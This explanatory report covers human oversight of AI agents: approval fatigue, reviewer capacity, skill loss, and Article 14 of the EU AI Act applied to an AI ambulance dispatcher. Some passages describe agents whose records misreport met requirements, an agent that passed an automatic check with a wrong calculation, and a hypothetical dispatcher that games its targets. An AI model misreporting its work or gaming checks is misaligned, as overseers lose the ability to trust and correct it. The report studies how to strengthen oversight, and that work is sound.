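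With so few participants, the true effects could be much larger or smaller. If the 15 percent time saving holds up, overseers could review more cases.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green check marks contributed to the false confidence. The display showed one beside each requirement that the agent's record listed as met, even if the record was wrong. A safer design would probably show the green mark only for requirements that something other than the agent had checked.

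### What experienced users do

People's habits may change over months of use, which short experiments can't show. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. New users turned it on in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent.

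Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. The rate rose from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent. A turn is the agent's work between starting and stopping.

Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users have changed strategy and learned when their attention matters. Users who approve every action have little need to interrupt, but once they let the agent run, they have to step in when it goes wrong.

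The figures are also consistent with growing complacency. Users may stop checking because the agent has usually been right, and they still leave about 91 percent of turns uninterrupted. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data more sceptically, stating in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

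More interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input.

The data can't show how well users supervise the agent because they don't include the number of mistakes that users missed. If the agent goes badly wrong in 9 percent of turns and users interrupt exactly those turns, they are supervising it very well. But if it goes badly wrong in 20 percent of turns, users who interrupt only 9 percent miss more than half of the turns that needed interrupting.

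Anthropic also found that people were less involved in harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on its models, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. People may supervise least on tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot, because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

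### Approval fatigue

A later test suggests that users who stop approving each action may not lose much protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who coded with the agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

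Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the test to explain why an automatic check was replacing most permission requests. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But even if ordinary users rejected three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve most of them.

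Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. The high approval rate by itself is weak evidence of carelessness, since most requests are probably safe. Some users who reject a plan may just prefer another approach, but they do seem to think about the plan. The operator of a coordinator would probably do better if asked a few questions about its main choices than if asked to approve every route.

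Fewer requests could even make a system safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows how with a computer model of an agent that proposes 125 actions, such as deleting files or publishing code. A guard program scores each action for risk, allows those with low scores and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action at review number ℓ is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

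where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance has fallen to 60 percent by the 45th review and stays at 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

| Reviews before tiring | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
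| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Oversight is safest when the guard sends the reviewer some actions but not all. If it sends too few, dangerous actions go ahead without review, but if it sends everything, the reviewer is already tired from checking harmless actions when a dangerous one arrives.

This result comes from a model rather than a study of people, and it follows from the model's assumption about fatigue. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study to measure the decline in real reviewers. The reviewer in the model never recovers, so the model doesn't account for breaks or shift changes. Anthropic's test supports the idea that attention declines, but its testers started at about 17 percent rather than 100.

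The model also has only one reviewer. Five reviewers who could each check 25 actions without tiring could cover all 125, and in the model they would catch every dangerous one. Sending fewer actions is therefore the best policy only if the company can't provide more reviewers or more rest.

Reviewer fatigue is harder to notice than a shortage of staff. When Waymo's remote team fell behind during the San Francisco blackout, its cars sat stopped in the street. A tired reviewer may still answer every request on time, so a company that measures only response times would not detect the problem.

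### Losing the skill to supervise

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI gradually weakens the skills needed to supervise it, which extends Bainbridge's point about operators who lose practice. They also warn that the AI itself could get worse. Companies often train models on human feedback, so approvals from inattentive reviewers could reinforce a model's mistakes.

*Looks Fine to Me* shows why a loss of skill would matter. Beginner programmers fixed 17 percent of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39 percent, and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The exact figures are uncertain because only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. If this pattern holds, practice at delegating work does not make up for lacking the skill to do it.

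Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said "my coding skills are getting rusty". Such remarks are weak evidence of skill loss, because people may misjudge their own abilities.

In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues followed doctors at several Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths less often than they had before its introduction. The study was observational, so changes in workload or patients could explain part of the decline.

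These doctors still performed colonoscopies themselves and used the AI only to help find growths. A dispatcher who hands all planning to a coordinator gets even less practice and might lose skill faster, although the study can't show how fast.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and giving them work that preserves their skills. Warehouse supervisors could preserve theirs by regularly planning part of a shift by hand, as Bainbridge suggested for process plants.

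### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes this worse, because people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Cognitive forcing methods make people think about a problem before they accept the AI's answer, for example by having them record their own answer first.

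Buçinca and colleagues tested several such methods in 2021 and found that they reduced overreliance on AI compared with showing an explanation alone. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that lets staff choose their own tools could therefore easily end up without the most effective ones.

Recording an answer first is practical for a doctor who looks at one scan, but not for a warehouse supervisor, who needs the coordinator because they can't draw up their own plan for forty robots every few minutes.

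The supervisor could instead decide in advance how to test the plan. In the two-aisle example, someone could work out beforehand that about 15 robots should use the narrow aisle, so a plan that sent 30 would stand out. The retailer's operator could write down, before the migration starts, that two people at the same address must keep separate accounts. None of the 2026 studies tested this method, but it addresses the most common problem in *Looks Fine to Me*, where more than half of the missed errors followed checks that weren't aimed at any particular requirement.

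Companies can also measure how often their overseers catch errors by planting some, as Anthropic did, provided that nobody can carry out the plans that contain them. If an overseer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 40 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 20 to 60 percent.

Showing overseers their results may help too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. They didn't check more often, but they were better at choosing what to check. Practice could explain some of the improvement, and one participant had begun to suspect a trap.

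Suspicion does harm when the coordinator is reliable. If planted errors made the overseer in the earlier example reject 10 percent of right plans instead of 5, the number of spoiled plans would double to almost 20 in 1,000, compared with the coordinator's own 10 mistakes. A company that plants errors should also count the right plans its overseers reject.

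## The human-oversight duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. It divides the duties between providers, which develop the systems and put them on the market, and deployers, the organisations that use them. The duties don't apply yet, and it is doubtful how far anyone can fulfil them for an AI system that coordinates decisions and whose reasoning nobody can follow.

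### When a coordinator counts as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex I covers AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These components are listed because a failure could endanger lives on a large scale, according to DATUREX's *Recital 55*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text.

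A system doesn't fall under this entry just because it coordinates important infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of draft European Commission guidelines, calls the entry a "narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once, including being intended for use as a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud-computing centre and so has a direct safety function.

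A controller that cools the same building is a harder case because its purpose is to save energy, but the servers could overheat if it failed and nothing took over. The Act's original definition, in Springlex's *Article 108 Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139*, included any component whose failure endangers people or property, which would probably cover most AI systems that control a power grid. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states that the notion of a safety component should be "targeted". A company that classified its system under the 2024 wording should check that classification again.

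A system that coordinates warehouse robots isn't on the infrastructure list. It could still be high-risk if it also manages workers, which is another Annex III use, or if it is part of regulated machinery.

Emergency dispatch has its own entry, so nobody has to prove that a dispatch system is a safety component. RAYVN's *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act*, a software company's blog post, quotes the entry, which covers AI that classifies emergency calls, sends out police, firefighters or ambulances, or decides who gets help first.

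### Dates and guidance

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that came into force six days earlier, postponed them. Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Omnibus didn't change the wording of Article 14, the main article on human oversight.

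Official guidance is still incomplete. The European Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation in May, and in September its website still referred readers to the draft. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidelines on risk management and quality management as still to come. AESIA, Spain's AI agency, devotes its *Human oversight guideline* to Article 14, but the guide refers to the June 2024 text of the Act.

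It is also unclear how to check compliance. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is "effective". Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards that include human oversight. The international AI standards that existed by that August gave no further instructions for making oversight effective.

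### Article 14 applied to an ambulance service

Suppose a city's ambulance service buys an AI dispatcher that ranks emergency calls by urgency, assigns an ambulance to each, and moves idle ambulances to parts of the city that have none. Nobody, including the provider, can follow its reasoning. It handles 120 calls an hour. Four human dispatchers watch it, and each could handle ten calls an hour by hand.

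The current text of *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires human oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The article also lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

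Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation. They don't have to follow its reasoning. The provider could test the AI dispatcher on old calls and report, for example, that it ranks 98 percent of urgent calls about adults correctly but only 85 percent of those about children. The human dispatchers would then know that they should listen to calls about children. But they would learn only about limitations that someone had thought to test for.

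Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. A training course could formally satisfy this requirement, but awareness is weak protection. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were given a warning and still missed most of the silent errors.

Correctly interpreting the output is harder. A dispatcher can learn that "priority 2" means an ambulance should arrive within 20 minutes without knowing why a call received that rank. The clause refers to the interpretation tools and methods "available", so it doesn't seem to require an explanation that nobody can produce. The service could comply even if its dispatchers couldn't tell whether a call ranked low because of the symptoms or because the caller spoke quietly.

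Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. The provider can easily add a button that sends a different ambulance, but if a dispatcher sends ambulance 7 to another call, the plan loses a vehicle needed elsewhere. The system should therefore replan after each override and show which callers would now wait longer. Reversal has limits too, because an ambulance that has driven ten minutes in the wrong direction can't recover the time.

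Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The ambulance service has the most trouble meeting this requirement.

### A stop button without enough dispatchers

If the dispatchers press the button, they can handle only 40 of the 120 calls that come in each hour. After half an hour, 40 calls are waiting, so the next caller would wait an hour if the dispatchers answered in order.

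Better preparation would help even without more staff. Suppose 30 of the 120 calls are life-threatening, and one dispatcher can sort a call in 30 seconds. Sorting then takes that dispatcher the whole hour, while the other three handle the 30 urgent calls. The 90 less urgent callers wait or get advice by phone. This works in an average hour but leaves no slack for a bad one. The service could gain some slack by keeping a simple program that sends the nearest free ambulance. The program would be worse than the AI dispatcher at covering the whole city, but the staff could understand and correct it.

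The Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system where appropriate, but it doesn't clearly require a backup. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but a backup is only one option for achieving this, since redundancy "may include backup or fail-safe plans".

The better argument for a mandatory fallback comes from the words "safe state" in Article 14. Stopping a dispatch system while people are calling about heart attacks isn't enough to put it in a safe state. On this reading, the provider complies only if something can take over the urgent calls. The reading is sensible, but courts haven't tested it because the duty doesn't apply yet.

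As Laux notes, the European Parliament proposed that people should not interfere with a system when this would increase the risks or harm performance. The final text of Article 14 omits this proposal, so the dispatchers have to judge for themselves whether pressing the button would make matters worse.

### What the ambulance service owes as deployer

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The table compares them with the provider's.

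| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight measures | Builds them in or specifies them | Carries out the ones the provider specifies |
| Overseers | Gives them suitable displays and controls | Chooses people with competence, training and authority, and supports them |
| Accuracy | States it in the instructions | Follows the instructions and checks any input data it controls |
| Faults | Makes the system resilient, possibly with a backup | Monitors the system, reports dangers and suspends use |

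The duty to suspend use makes a fallback necessary in practice, even if Article 15 leaves it optional. If the ambulance service has reason to think that the AI dispatcher presents a risk as the Act defines it, the service must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use of the system. If its only backup is four human dispatchers, suspending the system would leave two thirds of each hour's calls unanswered.

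The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, so their content matters a great deal. A responsible provider could require the service to keep enough trained staff to handle urgent calls by hand, while a less responsible one could write that a dispatcher must verify every assignment. With 120 assignments an hour, each of the four dispatchers would then have two minutes per assignment and no time for anything else. Article 26 leaves the service free to organise its own resources and sets no minimum number of staff.

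Public services must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. *Obligations on deployers*, a 2024 guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, says this assessment must describe the oversight measures and what the deployer will do if a risk becomes real. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a written fallback plan from the ambulance service. The guide also lists an exemption for specified critical infrastructure, where a fallback plan would be just as useful.

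The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral shows how human oversight can fail when overseers lack the training, authority and support that the Act requires. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes how an automatic detector that involved no AI picked up the fire but sent the monitoring office a message that didn't give the exact location. The employee on duty was alone and on his third day in the job. The guard he sent to check climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then called his manager, who didn't answer. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

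### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green's 2022 paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* makes the best-known case against duties of this kind. As Laux and Chiodo and colleagues summarise it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments rely on human overseers to protect the public from an algorithm's mistakes.
2. People mostly can't do this. They follow some algorithmic advice too readily, reject other advice too readily, and are poor judges of whether a prediction is accurate.
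3. Requiring oversight therefore leaves the algorithm's basic flaws in place.
4. The overseer's presence still makes the algorithm look acceptable, so agencies can keep using it.
5. When it causes harm, attention turns to the overseer, which protects the agency and the company that sold it.

An oversight requirement can fail to help, and it can also do harm by supporting the use of systems that agencies might otherwise have to fix or give up.

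The claim that people can't do the job is well supported, although whether it holds depends on the task and the person. In *Looks Fine to Me*, for example, advanced programmers did far better than beginners. Laux also notes that researchers still dispute the evidence on these biases.

Some evidence also supports the claim about appearances. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was involved. Chiodo and colleagues cite a study suggesting that human involvement makes people more willing to use AI but may make the results less accurate. In the ambulance service, a manager worried about the AI dispatcher making mistakes might approve the purchase after hearing that four people are watching it, without asking how many errors they catch.

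A flaw that overseers miss is less likely to go uncorrected under the AI Act than under a law that relied on overseers alone. Article 14 treats oversight as particularly important for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied, and Article 15 separately requires accuracy and resilience. If the AI dispatcher ranks calls about children badly, the provider may have to improve it regardless of how many people oversee it. But this protection depends on how well testing reveals the problem.

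### Three replies to Green

One reply is that overseers fail for reasons an organisation can identify and sometimes remove. According to Chiodo and colleagues' summary, Sterz and colleagues (2024) set four conditions for effective oversight: overseers must understand the system adequately, have enough self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene effectively, and have intentions that match the purpose of oversight. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' seminar report sets similar conditions. A company can check these conditions before it relies on an overseer. The ambulance service's dispatchers presumably want to save patients and can override assignments. Their self-control is more doubtful at the end of a busy shift, and they may never understand an opaque system well enough to catch a badly ranked call.

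Sterz and colleagues consider all four conditions necessary, so oversight is ineffective if any one is missing. The conditions therefore counter Green's argument only where an organisation can meet them all. Where it can't, they support his argument, and the organisation should admit that its overseers won't make the system safe.

Laux accepts much of Green's evidence and agrees that the solution lies in institutional design. He proposes building distrust of overseers into the system, as democracies do with people in power. He separates first-degree overseers, who can change a decision before it takes effect, from second-degree overseers, who review decisions afterwards and can correct them. Either kind may lack competence or have bad incentives. His six principles for building in this distrust are justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions,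 justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

In the ambulance service, this could mean that auditors serve limited terms, review past calls in panels and publish their findings. An audit next month comes too late for a child whose call the AI dispatcher ranked too low last night, but it can find a pattern that no single dispatcher would notice. Laux acknowledges that distrust doesn't guarantee a risk-free system. He was also writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal. *EU AI Act human oversight* points out that the final Act added more specific duties, including the deployer's duty to support its overseers.

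The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published guidance in September 2025. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) sets a stricter test than whether a person is present, though it offers no legal interpretation. Under this test, oversight is effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The ambulance service could apply the test by comparing the AI dispatcher's original assignments with the final ones and having doctors judge which were better.

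Much of the guidance concerns false assumptions about handovers and operators' authority. An automated system may not hand over control in an unusual case, because it may not recognise the case as unusual or may have no way to hand over. Operators may also lack real authority. When Britain's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust grades in 2020, about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how it used the algorithm.

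Operators may also hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it was right. If a patient dies, a dispatcher who overruled the AI has to justify the override, whereas one who followed it can say that the computer decided. The ambulance service could reduce this fear by reviewing a sample of the assignments that dispatchers accept as strictly as it reviews overrides.

The guidance's most useful recommendation is to presume that a system is automated when its operators rely heavily on its recommendations. The ambulance service would then choose its tests, limits and fallback as if the four dispatchers caught no errors. This answers Green better than hoping for more attentive people, because the plan still works if he is right that people cannot reliably catch a system's errors.

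### Who takes the blame

In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that here a person takes the damage and the technology and its owner are protected.

Chiodo and colleagues apply the idea to a March 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The operator had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept misclassifying her, and it first warned the operator with 0.2 seconds left. The operator had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and faced all of the criminal liability. The operator may have deserved some of the blame, but Uber had chosen an arrangement that required constant attention from someone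 with no tasks, and a safety investigation found that the company had a poor safety culture.

To make clearer how much a person can really influence a system, Chiodo and colleagues borrow a method from the mathematics of computation. They treat the AI as a program that can put questions to an outside source, in this case the human. A question counts as real only if different answers could lead to different results. Stopping the program doesn't count as a result, which gives three main arrangements:

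| Arrangement | Real questions | Example at the ambulance service |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The dispatcher can accept the assignment or stop the system |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The system offers three ambulances and the dispatcher picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | The system asks about road closures, then about stairs, and plans again after each answer |

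A stop button alone therefore gives the dispatchers only trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues argue that this can't be "effective" oversight under Article 14, and that the law should require at least endpoint action and ideally involved interaction. The minimum is reasonable, but a dispatcher with two minutes per assignment may not have time for the several rounds of questions that involved interaction can take, and a delay could harm the patient.

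The classification also depends on what a person could change, even if they never change anything. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice treated an agency's credit score as a solely automated decision where lenders relied heavily on it, even though someone at the lender formally decided. By the same logic, if a dispatcher always picks the first of three suggested ambulances, the decision is effectively automated.

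More involvement also makes blame harder to assign. If a dispatcher answers six questions and the system then sends the wrong ambulance, the cause could be any of the answers, how the system used them, or a question it failed to ask. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. Careful records could reduce it by letting an investigator rerun the same version of the system with one answer changed. That would show how the system reacts, but not how the dispatcher would have answered the system's next questions.

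When nobody can identify the cause, courts could divide the liability. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about workers who developed a fatal cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the cancer, so each employer paid damages in proportion to how long it had exposed the worker. Blame for a bad dispatch would be harder to divide, because nothing comparable to exposure time can be measured. Still, dividing it would be fairer than leaving all of it with whoever was on duty.

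In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh apply the same concern to AI agents. They argue that a person can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the agent, can see enough of what it is doing, and have real control over it. The builders of the agents they observed mostly provided ways to intervene but neglected to help people understand the agent or see what it was doing, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

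The report's main evidence comes from fieldwork in a biology laboratory that was testing agents. One agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies but used the speed of a single fly instead. The result passed the automatic check because that fly's speed happened to be close to the average. An AI dispatcher could similarly meet its target for urgent calls by ranking the hard-to-reach ones as less urgent. The report doesn't measure how often such failures happen or whether its recommendations prevent them.

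Passi and Singh want builders and deployers to share responsibility for oversight. Builders should let users trace each part of a result back to the steps that produced it. Deployers should decide in advance who may halt an agent, withdraw its access or demand an independent review, and give those people time for the work. Deployers should also secure access to the relevant records before adopting a system, so that an investigation doesn't depend on the supplier's goodwill.

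For the ambulance service, the records would have to include what the dispatcher could see, how long they had to decide and which options the system gave them. An investigator could then tell a dispatcher who ignored a clear warning from one who never had a chance to notice the mistake. Article 26 requires the service to keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. The service should keep them much longer, because a family may take more than six months to find out that an ambulance went to the wrong place.
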